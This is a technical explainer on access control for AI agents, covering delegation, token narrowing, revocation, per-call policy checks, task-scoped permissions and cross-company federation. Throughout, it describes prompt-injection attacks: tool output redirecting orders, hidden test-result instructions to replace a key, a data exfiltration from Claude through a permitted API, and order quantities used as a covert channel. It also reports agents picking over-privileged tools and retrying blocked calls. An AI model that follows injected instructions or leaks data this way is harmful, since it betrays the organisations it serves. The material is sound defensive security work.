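A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do what they have no authority to do themselves. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States describe a hypothetical case in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then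 takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully written requests to exploit the agent's privileges, changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

The intersection rule would block much of this. While the purchasing agent works on the manager's bearing order, it has only the three permissions in the table. It cannot change a contract or approve a payment, whatever the tool sends it. If the tool made a request under its own identity, the agent could not do anything for it that the tool lacked permission to do itself.

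The attacker can still get a fraudulent order placed. During the manager's own task, the compromised tool returns text containing an instruction to buy from a different supplier. If the model follows the instruction, the agent places the order under the manager's delegation. The manager and the agent are both allowed to create orders, and the manager delegated that permission, so the intersection contains `order.create`.

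The same guidance describes a simpler case that the intersection rule does prevent. An agent that installs software updates can write to nearly every file on the company's machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it applies the patch and deletes the logs. Under the rule, the deletion would fail because the employee has no right to delete logs. It would still succeed if an administrator with that right pasted in the same request from a malicious support ticket.

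Muruaga adds two checks. One compares each action with earlier actions in the session, because an agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can combine the two to leak a file. The other compares each action with the task description the user declared at the start.

Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test would not depend on how well a model resists manipulation. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing attacks on agents, the design cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero. It also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, another test set. The task check cut destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

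The design achieved these gains but reduced the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. It also does not check the values inside a call, so it treats an order for 2,000 bearings like an order for 200. Limits on those values belong in task-level permissions.

Muruaga also proves two theorems. The first is that the resources a compromised agent can reach never increase along a chain:

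reach(agent *i*) ⊆ reach(agent *i* − 1)

Each resource has a damage score, and each session has a budget for total damage. An intersection cannot add resources, and each agent inherits the amount that earlier agents have used, so neither the set of resources nor the remaining budget can grow. The proof would fail if agents started with fresh budgets. The second theorem is that no permitted sequence of actions produces a prohibited combination. It assumes that the organisation has listed every dangerous combination and that the system approves actions one at a time. The first assumption is hard to meet in a company with hundreds of tools.

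### Tokens that narrow

An access token often works for many requests. If the portal's own components pass the agent's token to each other, someone who steals it could place a larger order. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token as soon as it reaches the portal. This short-lived token contains a unique transaction number and details such as the amount. It can't be used as an access token, for another transaction, or to change the amount. They also warn tool developers against forwarding an agent's access token to the services behind the tool. The tool should exchange it for a new one instead.

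These exchanges require a call to a server each time. With a macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, an agent can narrow the authority by itself. The service that issues the macaroon signs it with a secret key, using HMAC, a function that computes a digest from a key and a message. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

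new signature = HMAC(old signature, "orders up to 1,000 euros")

The holder then passes on the token with the restriction and only the new signature. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove this one, because it cannot work back to the old signature. The service has the original key, so it can repeat every step and check the result. A basic macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief can use a stolen copy within its restrictions.

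*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task and then issues them as macaroons. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening the selection, but does not correct a selection that was too broad to begin with.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that a few early proposals agree on the main points: a system should preserve the delegation chain, narrow authority at each step, tie authority to one task or call, and leave evidence for an audit. None has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for a machine and clearly enough for the user who approves it. For example, a manager understands "Restock the bearings", but the instruction does not specify which suppliers the agent may contact.

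### Withdrawing one branch

Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the manager's original token becomes invalid, the quote agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on to it. Even then, the company has to work out which agents should lose access.

Suppose the purchasing agent and a maintenance agent have each delegated `budget.read` to the quote agent, which has passed it on to a reporting agent. If the company then withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation, software that treats the chain as a tree would cut off the quote agent and everything below it, even though the maintenance agent's delegation is still valid.

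Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result by treating the delegations as links in a graph *G*. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. When the company withdraws link *e*, the agents that should lose authority are:

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example, no agent loses its only path. But if the company withdraws both delegations to the quote agent at once, both the quote agent and the reporting agent should lose access. Software that calculates each withdrawal separately would miss this, because the other path would still be intact in each calculation. In about 21% of the batches of withdrawals that Liu and colleagues tried on random graphs, this mistake left some agents with authority they should have lost.

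They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 single withdrawals. The tree method removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. It cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where another path survived. A method that followed links only within one organisation was right in 49.0% of cases, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another organisation. Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, so these rates don't show how often companies would have the problem. Their rule also doesn't suit permissions that need several approvals at once, and it doesn't specify how quickly notice of a withdrawal spreads.

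Ibrahim and Li avoid part of this problem by keeping the delegations in a central graph and checking it on every call, so removing a link takes effect at the next check. They prove that the system lets an agent use a resource only if some person has permission to use that resource, an unbroken chain of delegation runs from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. On synthetic data with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Slow checks became more common in large graphs, where the mean check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents.

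### One agent for a whole team

Most of these examples have one manager, but a company may want a single purchasing agent for a manager, three buyers and an accounts clerk. The simplest arrangement gives the agent every permission anyone on the team has. A buyer could then ask for figures that only the manager may see, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The Five Eyes agencies give the similar example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.

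The agent could instead have only the permissions that all five people share. This is safe, but the manager would get little use from an agent that can do no more than the clerk. Acting on the agent's own authority works well for information that the whole team may see, such as stock levels. It also gives anyone who joins the team access to everything the agent can reach.

For most tasks, it makes more sense to use the permissions of whoever made the current request. Token exchange lets the agent get a separate token for each person, with that person in the `sub` field. The authorisation check must then take the person into account. Ibrahim and Li's theorem guarantees that someone who has the permission has delegated to the agent, but this may not be the person the agent is currently working for. If the manager and a buyer both delegate to the same agent, the manager's permission could satisfy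 the check during the buyer's task. A separate agent identity for each user would prevent this.

The person making a request may be allowed to see the answer when others who can read the reply are not. The manager might ask in a team chat for the highest price the company will pay for bearings. The finance system approves the request, and the agent posts the answer where all five can read it. In a shared channel, the agent should reveal only what every reader may see and send the rest privately to the person who asked.

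Memory causes a similar but delayed leak. Suppose the manager asks about the maximum price in a private conversation, and the agent saves a note for future negotiations. Later, a buyer asks what the company would pay. The agent has the right token for the buyer, but it finds the answer in its notes and never calls the finance system, so no access check takes place. Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions, so the results do not cover this case.

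The company can give each user a separate memory, much as Amazon's vault stores each token under one agent and one user. The agent could not then use what it learned from one buyer to help another. Alternatively, a shared memory could label each note with the permissions needed for its sources, and check that the current user has them whenever the agent retrieves the note. A summary of three documents would require permission for all three. The program around the model would have to attach the labels, since the model might leave them out when it rewrites a note.

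Checking at retrieval also helps when somebody's access changes. Zhou and Zhang warn that a saved result can remain available after access to its source is lost. If the company moves the manager to another department and withdraws access to the budget, the agent could still answer from an old note unless it checks the manager's access again.

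## Authorisation inside the organisation: limiting each action

An agent with a valid identity and delegation can still misuse its permissions, so the organisation also has to decide what the agent may do on each call. Most organisations control their own staff fairly loosely in this respect. A buyer at the manufacturer may be able to add suppliers, edit prices and place orders of any size, and may work there for years without misusing that access.

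### Why an employee's access is risky for an agent

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) attributes this to safeguards outside the computer system. Employees follow procedures, answer to supervisors and need a colleague's approval for some decisions. They can lose money, their reputation or their job for misconduct. They also recognise when an action would be wrong even though the system allows it. A company can build some of these safeguards into software, for example by requiring independent approval of a payment. But an agent has no career to lose, and the company can't assume that it will notice unusual circumstances and hold back.

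Suppose the manager wants bearings by Friday and the usual supplier has none. A buyer would probably ask what to do. The agent might register a new supplier, or use an administrator's key left in a shared folder. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents can try many routes to a goal and may use unexpected tools or data. Even an agent with narrow permissions may find an orphaned credential, one that still works although nobody is responsible for it.

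Agents also choose tools with more privilege than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, observes that companies usually instead give agents one fixed set of credentials that covers every tool the role might ever need. Noyan argues for withholding credentials on the grounds that an agent can't misuse one it doesn't have, however it reasons.

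### One request from start to finish

Suppose the purchasing agent needs to order 200 bearings at 20 euros each. The manufacturer requires every order to go into its finance system before it goes to a supplier, so the agent must first create a 4,000-euro purchase order there.

1. The model outputs the name of the ordering function, a part number, a quantity and a supplier. The agent's program adds its access token and sends the request.
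2. A policy enforcement point in front of the finance system intercepts the request. It checks that the token is genuine and current, and reads from it that the agent is acting for the purchasing manager.
3. The enforcement point asks the policy decision point whether to allow the order.
4. The decision point looks up the facts it needs, such as whether the manager's delegation is still active and whether the supplier is on the approved list. It then applies the company's rules, including the limit of 5,000 euros per order.
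5. If the answer is yes, the enforcement point forwards the request to the finance system. If it is no, the agent receives an error, which goes into the model's context, and the model may try something else.

The question in step 3 might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent"
  },
  "action": { "name": "create" },
  "resource": {
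    "type": "purchase_order",
    "id": "draft-881",
    "properties": { "supplier": "S-17", "amount_eur": 4000 }
  },
  "context": { "on_behalf_of": "manager@manufacturer.example" }
}
```

The reply can be as short as `{"decision": true}`. This format follows AuthZEN, an interface from the OpenID Foundation that NIST lists among the emerging standards for finer control. With a common interface, enforcement points from several vendors can use one decision point. AuthZEN standardises the request but not the rules for deciding it, so the company still has to define what counts as an approved supplier. The enforcement point also has to take the amount from the order itself, because an agent's description of it could be wrong.

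The arrangement protects the finance system only if every route to it passes through an enforcement point. An agent that can also run commands on the finance database could skip the check. Many agents lack this check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found that they limit which tools an agent can call but don't authorise each call by default. An agent with access to the ordering tool could then order any quantity from any supplier.

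### A permission in a token or a lookup on each call

The example above follows the pull sequence. In the push sequence, the agent's token would already contain the permission, so the finance system could approve the order quickly, even while the authorisation server was down.

The disadvantage is that a token, like a certificate, can become out of date before it expires. If the company withdraws a permission ten minutes after issuing a one-hour token, the agent can keep using that permission for another 50 minutes. At one call per second, that is 3,000 calls. With a lookup, the finance system would refuse the next call, but every call would take longer. The finance system would also depend on the decision point. If the decision point failed, either work would stop or requests would go through unchecked.

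A cached authorisation decision can go stale, as a token can. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance describes a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and calls internal tools to retrieve account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another vendor without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent still relies on a cached "allow", so it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. Because this agent is poorly isolated from others, the attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, accesses data and manipulates payments.

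The guidance recommends a central decision point that verifies identity and permission for each request. In this scenario, however, the decision point would allow the request again if it relied on the same broad grant from start-up. To block it, the rules would have to depend on the request itself, for example by requiring an open ticket from the customer whose account the agent would change.

A company can combine the two methods. For example, it could let the purchasing agent read stock levels with a token but require a lookup for every order. The enforcement point could also reuse a decision for a few seconds, so a withdrawn permission would keep working for at most that long.

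Even a recent authorisation decision can be out of date by the time the action happens. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent gets approval for an order, which then waits in a queue. While it waits, conditions change and the agent's trading limit falls. Shajari's system gives the agent's authority a version number, or epoch, that increases whenever the authority changes. The order carries epoch 41 but the current epoch is 42, so the enforcement point at the end of the queue rejects it, and the order needs a completely new authorisation.

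Nobody edited the policy in this example. Shajari calls the approach assurance-conditioned authorisation, because the agent's authority depends on evidence that it can be trusted under current conditions. If the company tested the agent only in calm markets, those tests don't justify letting it trade independently during a crash, so the system might cut its limits or allow it only to make recommendations. A new model or a new set of instructions can have the same effect, even if the agent's identity doesn't change. Better evidence can restore authority, up to a ceiling set by the responsible person or organisation. Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in one field, using a simulated broker. These tests show that the software can reject outdated orders, but not that a company could reliably list which evidence depends on which conditions.

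### From roles to a single order

The simplest rules use roles. Everyone with the role of buyer gets the same permissions, and the company could assign that role to the purchasing agent. This is easy to administer, but the agent then always has all of a buyer's permissions, whatever it is working on.

Rules based on attributes also depend on properties of the agent, the resource and the situation. A rule might allow the agent to create an order only if the supplier is approved, the amount is below 5,000 euros and the request comes from the company's network. Other systems base permissions on recorded relationships, so the agent might be allowed to open a document because the manager it works for owns the folder containing it. Ibrahim and Li prefer this method partly because an assistant can then reuse the company's existing rules for an employee's documents, with further limits such as permission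 to edit proposals but not budgets.

OAuth scopes name groups of permitted operations and are often broad. For example, the scope `order.create` does not limit the size of the order. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 randomly selected apps that use Google accounts and concluded that Google's scopes are not detailed enough, so apps have to fetch raw data and discard what they don't need. With an agent, the unneeded data may enter the model's context before the agent discards it.

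Scope names can also mislead the people who grant access. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compares Google Calendar's scopes by the functions they permit. The scope `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but permits fewer functions.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let a program ask for something much more specific. The purchasing agent could send the authorisation server this request for one order of up to 5,000 euros:

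```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "locations": ["https://finance.manufacturer.example"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "supplier": "S-17",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "5000.00" },
    "max_orders": 1
  }
]
```

The standard defines `type`, `locations` and `actions`. The manufacturer would have to define the other fields and program the finance system to enforce them. Enforcing the limit of one order also requires a record of earlier orders, since a signed token doesn't change after the agent uses it.

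### Access for the length of a task

Just-in-time access also limits how long a permission lasts. The purchasing agent has no permission to order anything until the stock falls below 50. It then receives permission for one order, which ends when the task does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this for high-impact actions, and advises organisations to withdraw any extra rights granted for part of a task as soon as that part is finished. If only the agent can report that a task is over, an agent that fails to do so could keep its access indefinitely, so the permission also needs an expiry time.

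In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that permissions should follow the current task rather than last for a whole session. In their system, a language model writes short-lived permissions called leases, and conventional software checks the leases before any action takes effect.

Limits on time and number of calls are not enough by themselves. *AgentCap* (2026) compared three arrangements in a small scenario with three malicious calls. An agent with unrestricted access made all three. When the only limits were on lifetime and number of calls, eight calls went through before the allowance ran out. *AgentCap*'s task-specific permissions blocked all three malicious calls. In another scenario, the agent received only the four permissions its task needed, out of eight available, and could still perform every legitimate action.

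### Three systems that derive permissions from a task

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent, MiniScope and CapScope generate them. Conventional software then checks every tool call against the generated rules. This check doesn't depend on whether the model has recognised an attack.

**Progent.** Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write rules about tools and their arguments. The model sees the user's request and the list of tools. For the purchasing manager's request, it might produce:

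```text
allow stock.query   when part = "6204"
allow order.create  when supplier = "S-17" and quantity <= 300
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so an order for 2,000 bearings would fail. A rule can also forbid a call, and such rules take priority over those that allow it. As the agent works, the language model can propose changes to the policy. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the two versions:

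calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy

If this holds, the new policy is no broader than the old one, and Progent applies it automatically. If not, the change needs approval. Only 6% of updates in the tests were such expansions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o, which they used both to run the agent and to write the policies. They simulated a careless user by having Progent approve every policy expansion. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in Agent Security Bench, which has ten types of agent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion in AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Progent requires extra computation because it uses a language model to write the first policy and to check after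 each tool call whether the policy needs an update.

The AgentDojo results leave out two attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. Progent cannot prevent attacks of this kind, because the malicious choice is within the agent's permissions. The purchasing agent has the same weakness when several approved suppliers sell the same bearing, because an email could persuade it to choose the most expensive one.

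**MiniScope.** Zhu and colleagues work with the OAuth scopes that services already offer. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope knows from each service's documentation which scopes permit each call, and it selects the set of scopes with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(*s*) × *x*(*s*), with at least one selected scope for every planned call

Here *x*(*s*) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight of a scope is the number of functions it permits. Suppose a plan needs one function for reading stock and one for reading the budget. A stock scope permits three functions, a budget scope permits four, and a general finance scope permits twelve, including the two the plan needs. The two narrow scopes have a total weight of 7, so MiniScope selects them over the general scope, which has a weight of 12.

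The user can then refuse these scopes or allow them once, for the session or always. MiniScope keeps the real credentials, gives the agent a session token and checks each call before passing it on. If an email tricks the agent into adding a deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for broader access and can reject it. MiniScope doesn't stop misuse of a scope the user has already granted.

The number of functions is a crude measure of risk. A scope that permits one harmless function and one that deletes records scores 2, while a scope with ten harmless functions scores 10. The system by Zhu and colleagues lets developers substitute other measures.

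MiniScope was tested with artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The evaluation covered the size of the permission sets, delay and user effort, but not the share of attacks blocked or tasks completed. MiniScope added 1–7% to an agent's running time. Commercial language models selecting permissions for the same purpose reached 70–83% of the optimum, and open models 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions at rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

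**CapScope.** *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) focuses on coding agents that divide work among sub-agents. Before any agent opens a file, a language model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. CapScope turns this prediction into an upper limit on the agents' permissions, which nothing they read later can raise. Each sub-agent then receives only the permissions within this limit that its own job requires.

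For example, one sub-agent runs a program's tests and another edits the code. An attacker hides a message in the test results, claiming that a security key has changed and asking the agent to replace it with one the attacker knows. The file containing the key is an ordinary part of the project, so a list of dangerous files wouldn't include it. But the sub-agent that reads the message has no permission to edit code, so CapScope blocks the change.

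Bouras and colleagues gave agents five small Python programs to repair and hid malicious instructions in five kinds of places, such as comments and test results. They ran each combination of program and hiding place three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs in total.

| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
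| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Task policy shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Giving each agent separate permissions brought the largest improvement. A shared policy has to let every agent edit code, because one of them needs to. All three attacks that got past CapScope came from an instruction file that the agent loads automatically.

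CapScope more than doubled the mean time compared with no limits. Its median time was 208 seconds, but five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the mean. The model repeated a blocked request in 27 of the 34 runs in which it attempted the attack. These repeated requests caused some of the delay, though the experiment did not separate their effect from other causes. Two of the seven repair failures occurred because the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the faulty code. The experiment used a single model and small programs, so it provides little evidence about long projects, where predicting the necessary permissions would be harder.

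These results don't show which system is best, because the tests used different tasks, attacks and metrics. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for such comparisons. It recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented.

### From a goal to exact permissions

All three systems depend on turning a goal in ordinary language into exact permissions, a problem nobody has solved. The purchasing agent could restock the bearings by ordering from the usual supplier, moving stock from another factory or asking a new supplier for a quote, and each method needs different permissions. Zhou and Zhang point out that users normally give only the goal, while the agent chooses the method as it learns more. A successful result therefore doesn't prove that the agent stayed within the authority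 the user meant to give it.

Deciding when to set an agent's permissions is also difficult. CapScope sets them before the agent reads anything, when nobody yet knows everything the task will involve. MiniScope sets them once there is a plan, but it calculates the smallest set of permissions for that plan even if the plan is bad. Progent can revise its policy as the agent learns more, but by then the agent may have read text from an attacker.

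A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Permission to order from a supplier and permission to move stock from another factory are each enough to restock the bearings, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's description doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. It also reports that scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege were removed from ToolPrivBench, a test of whether agents choose overly powerful tools. Agents will still meet such cases at work, and a good score on that test is little evidence of how they will handle them.

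### Who writes the policy

An administrator knows the company's rules but not what the manager will ask for next week. To avoid blocking legitimate work, the administrator tends to allow everything that any purchasing task might need. Forbidding a few dangerous actions doesn't solve this, since the fixed list in the CapScope experiment prevented almost no attacks. Handwritten rules can work very well when the author understands the task. Shi and colleagues used them to reduce successful attacks in Agent Security Bench to zero. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes writing them.

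The manager knows the purpose of the task but may not know what a scope called `finance.readonly` includes. A manager who gets many permission requests may also start approving them without reading them.

A language model can write a policy for each task in seconds, but it can leave out a necessary permission, as in the two failed CapScope repairs, or include one that is too broad. Conventional software can check that a new policy is no broader than the old one or that it stays within an upper limit, but not whether it matches what the manager meant.

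It makes sense to divide the work among all three. In Progent, a policy for a particular task can't permit anything the organisation's general policy forbids. The manufacturer's administrator could require approved suppliers and a maximum of 5,000 euros per order. A model could write narrower rules for each task, and the manager would decide only when the agent needed something outside them. At 20 euros per bearing, the administrator's limit would block an order for 2,000 bearings (40,000 euros) but allow one for 240 (4,800 euros), even if the manager had wanted 200.

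## Access across the boundary with outside parties

An order that satisfies every rule at the manufacturer can still fail at the supplier's portal, because the supplier has its own rules and cannot see the manufacturer's. This is what Vollbrecht and colleagues called roaming, with the manufacturer vouching for the agent.

Neither organisation has all the facts, since only the supplier knows how many bearings it has and only the manufacturer knows whether the purchasing manager still works there. Vollbrecht and colleagues proposed two ways to combine such facts. One organisation can ask the other for the facts it needs, or it can send a provisional approval with conditions for the other to check. The manufacturer could, for example, approve any order of up to 5,000 euros and rely on the supplier to check the amount. They thought keeping a current copy of the other side's data would take too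 many resources. Reading the other side's staff directory would not always work either, because two organisations that deal through a broker may have no relationship with each other.

A request may also need approval from a third organisation. To save time, the supplier might confirm an order before its freight company has accepted the delivery. The supplier then needs a way to withdraw the confirmation if the freight company refuses. By then, the purchasing agent may already have told the manager that the bearings are on their way.

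### A key from the supplier, or a certificate from home

Most business portals offer the simplest arrangement, an API key. The supplier opens an account for the manufacturer, issues a key and limits it to placing orders within the 20,000 euros of credit. This is hardly roaming, since the supplier both issues and checks the key, and the manufacturer's identity system is not involved. The supplier learns only that somebody with the manufacturer's key placed an order. A manufacturer with 40 suppliers also has 40 keys to store and replace, each under a different supplier's rules.

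Federation lets the supplier check a credential that the manufacturer issued. With SPIFFE, which already gives the purchasing agent its workload identity, each organisation publishes its trust domain's public keys at a web address. The other organisation downloads them regularly, so either can replace a key without special arrangements. The supplier accepts the manufacturer's keys only for identifiers that begin with `spiffe://manufacturer.example/`, so the manufacturer cannot vouch for another customer's agent. If the supplier also federates with its freight company, the manufacturer doesn't have to accept the freight company's programs.

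The agent then connects with the certificate it uses inside its own organisation, so nobody has to create a second secret. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts SPIFFE, gave it its highest maturity level in 2022. But the certificate identifies only the program, so the supplier cannot tell from it whether the agent is buying for the manager or for a buyer with a lower spending limit.

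OAuth can also carry the user's identity across the boundary. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes a general method that repeats the same protocol at every boundary between trust domains. The manufacturer's authorisation server signs a statement about the user, and the supplier's server exchanges the statement for an access token of its own. The method is still an Internet-Draft that deliberately leaves many details open, and its June 2026 version was due to expire on 4 December.

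### The Identity Assertion grant, message by message

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) fills in those details for one common case. Many companies use single sign-on, which lets staff log in once to an identity provider and then open many applications, including other companies' applications. Suppose the manager already reaches both the purchasing application and the supplier's portal this way. To connect the two, the manager would normally have to approve the connection at the supplier's authorisation server, and the manufacturer's identity provider would have no record of it. With this grant, the identity provider decides whether to allow the connection, and the manager sees no approval screen.

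Both sides need some preparation. The supplier must already accept the manufacturer's identity provider for single sign-on, and the purchasing application must have a registration with the identity provider and another with the supplier. An order then takes six messages or exchanges:

1. The manager logs in to the purchasing application. The identity provider sends the application an identity assertion, a signed statement of who has logged in.
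2. The application, which runs the agent, sends this assertion back to the identity provider. It asks for a grant addressed to the supplier's authorisation server, with permission to create orders. This is the token exchange of RFC 8693.
3. The identity provider authenticates the application and checks whether the manager may use it with this supplier. If so, it returns a signed grant.
4. The application sends the grant to the supplier's authorisation server and authenticates there with its second registration.
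5. The supplier's server checks the grant, finds the manager's account and applies its own policy. It then returns an access token.
6. The agent sends its order to the portal with this access token. The portal checks the token and never has to deal with the manufacturer's identity provider.

The grant from step 3 might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
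  "sub": "employee-4471",
  "aud": "https://auth.supplier.example",
  "client_id": "manufacturer-purchasing",
  "jti": "9e43f81b",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "scope": "order.create"
}
```

The `aud` (audience) field restricts the grant to one supplier, and `jti` gives it a unique identifier. The two times give the application five minutes to use it. The purchasing application could not have sent the original assertion straight to the supplier, because the application itself is that assertion's audience. The grant can also contain the detailed authorisation fields that limit an order to a maximum amount. This limit is a modern form of the conditional approval in roaming.

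The identity provider learns which employee connected which application to which supplier, but not what the agent then ordered. The supplier learns the employee's identifier, which an API key would not have disclosed. If the manager has no account yet, the supplier may create one during step 5. One identity service may host thousands of companies, and the same employee number can exist at several of them. To prevent the supplier from matching the wrong person, Parecki and colleagues require a unique combination of issuer, company and user.

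The supplier alone issues the final token and decides what it permits. The supplier can refuse a valid grant or allow less than the manufacturer asked for. The manufacturer relies on the supplier to enforce the 5,000-euro limit.

| | API key from the supplier | Federated certificate | Identity Assertion grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier learns | Somebody has the manufacturer's key | Which program is calling | Which employee and application are involved |
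| What the manufacturer controls | Who receives the key | Which programs get certificates | Which employees and applications get grants |
| How the manufacturer withdraws access | It asks the supplier to cancel the key | It stops renewing the certificate | It refuses further grants |
| What may continue to work | Every copy, until the supplier cancels the key | The certificate, until it expires | The access token, until it expires |

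In all three columns, the supplier can cut off the manufacturer without anyone else's help. The Identity Assertion grant gives the manufacturer the finest control, but it also makes the manufacturer's identity provider a more valuable target, because an attacker who took over the provider could obtain grants for every supplier that trusted it.

The grant also works poorly for some purchases. It always concerns a user, so it does not cover an agent that reorders bearings on its own authority. Its required fields identify one employee and one application, which leaves no obvious place to record a second agent that helped with the order. A small supplier may not support single sign-on and will probably keep issuing keys.

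The draft comes from the IETF's OAuth working group and is not yet a standard. Version 04 appeared on 21 May 2026 and was due to expire on 22 November, as Internet-Drafts last six months unless a new version replaces them. Parecki (2026) told the group's mailing list in May that several implementers had given feedback while building parts of the draft.

### Controlling what leaves

None of these credentials limits where else the purchasing agent can send data. For that the manufacturer can use an egress gateway, a proxy through which all outgoing traffic must pass. The agent's machine has no other route to the Internet. Its rules might be:

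```text
GET   portal.supplier.example/catalogue/*   allow
POST  portal.supplier.example/orders        allow, at most 10 kB
any   any other address                     refuse
```

GET is the usual web method for reading a page, and POST for submitting data. The gateway records every request, including those it refuses, with the agent's identity, the destination, the amount of data and the decision.

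When the agent opens an encrypted connection to the portal, a simple gateway can read the server's name but not the method, the path or the order. To enforce the rules above, the gateway has to decrypt the traffic and open a second connection to the supplier. The agent must therefore accept a certificate from the manufacturer's own certificate authority, and everything the agent sends becomes readable at the gateway. The gateway would also end the agent's mutual TLS connection, as the load balancer in front of the portal does, so the agent would have to sign its messages.

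Restricting which HTTP methods an agent can use gives only partial protection. An agent that is only allowed to read pages can still send out confidential figures by putting them in the address of a page it requests. Looking up a server's name can also send data out, because the name may contain the data, so the gateway should do the lookups. With MCP over the web, an agent calls every tool by sending a POST to the same address, so a rule about methods and paths can't distinguish a tool that looks up a delivery date from one that publishes a file. The gateway has to read the message to find the tool's name.

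An agent restricted to a short list of destinations can still leak data, particularly when one of them serves many customers. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude, whose environment for running code could reach only a few sites by default, including Anthropic's own API. Hidden instructions made Claude upload a user's data to that API with Rehberger's API key, so the file went to his account even though the destination was permitted.

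A gateway can prevent this version by removing any credential the agent supplies and adding the company's own. Microsoft and Google also let a proxy add a request field that restricts logins to accounts from approved organisations. Neither measure helps when the permitted recipient should not have the data. The purchasing agent has to send text to the supplier, and that text might include the highest price the manufacturer would pay. Filters can recognise a card number or an access key by its format, but a sentence like "we could go a little above 23" looks like ordinary correspondence.

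Removing the free text reduces the information an agent can leak through this channel but doesn't eliminate the leak. If the agent may order any quantity from 100 to 355 bearings, there are 256 possible orders, and each can carry log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information. An attacker could instruct the agent to add its maximum price to 100. An order for 124 bearings would then reveal a limit of 24 euros while looking normal to the gateway.

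### Agents that arrive from outside

A customer's agent may also visit the manufacturer's website to buy spare parts for a machine the customer bought. Anyone can write a customer's name in a request, so the manufacturer needs some proof of where the agent comes from. The three arrangements for the supplier's portal also work for incoming agents, but only if the customer already has an agreement with the manufacturer.

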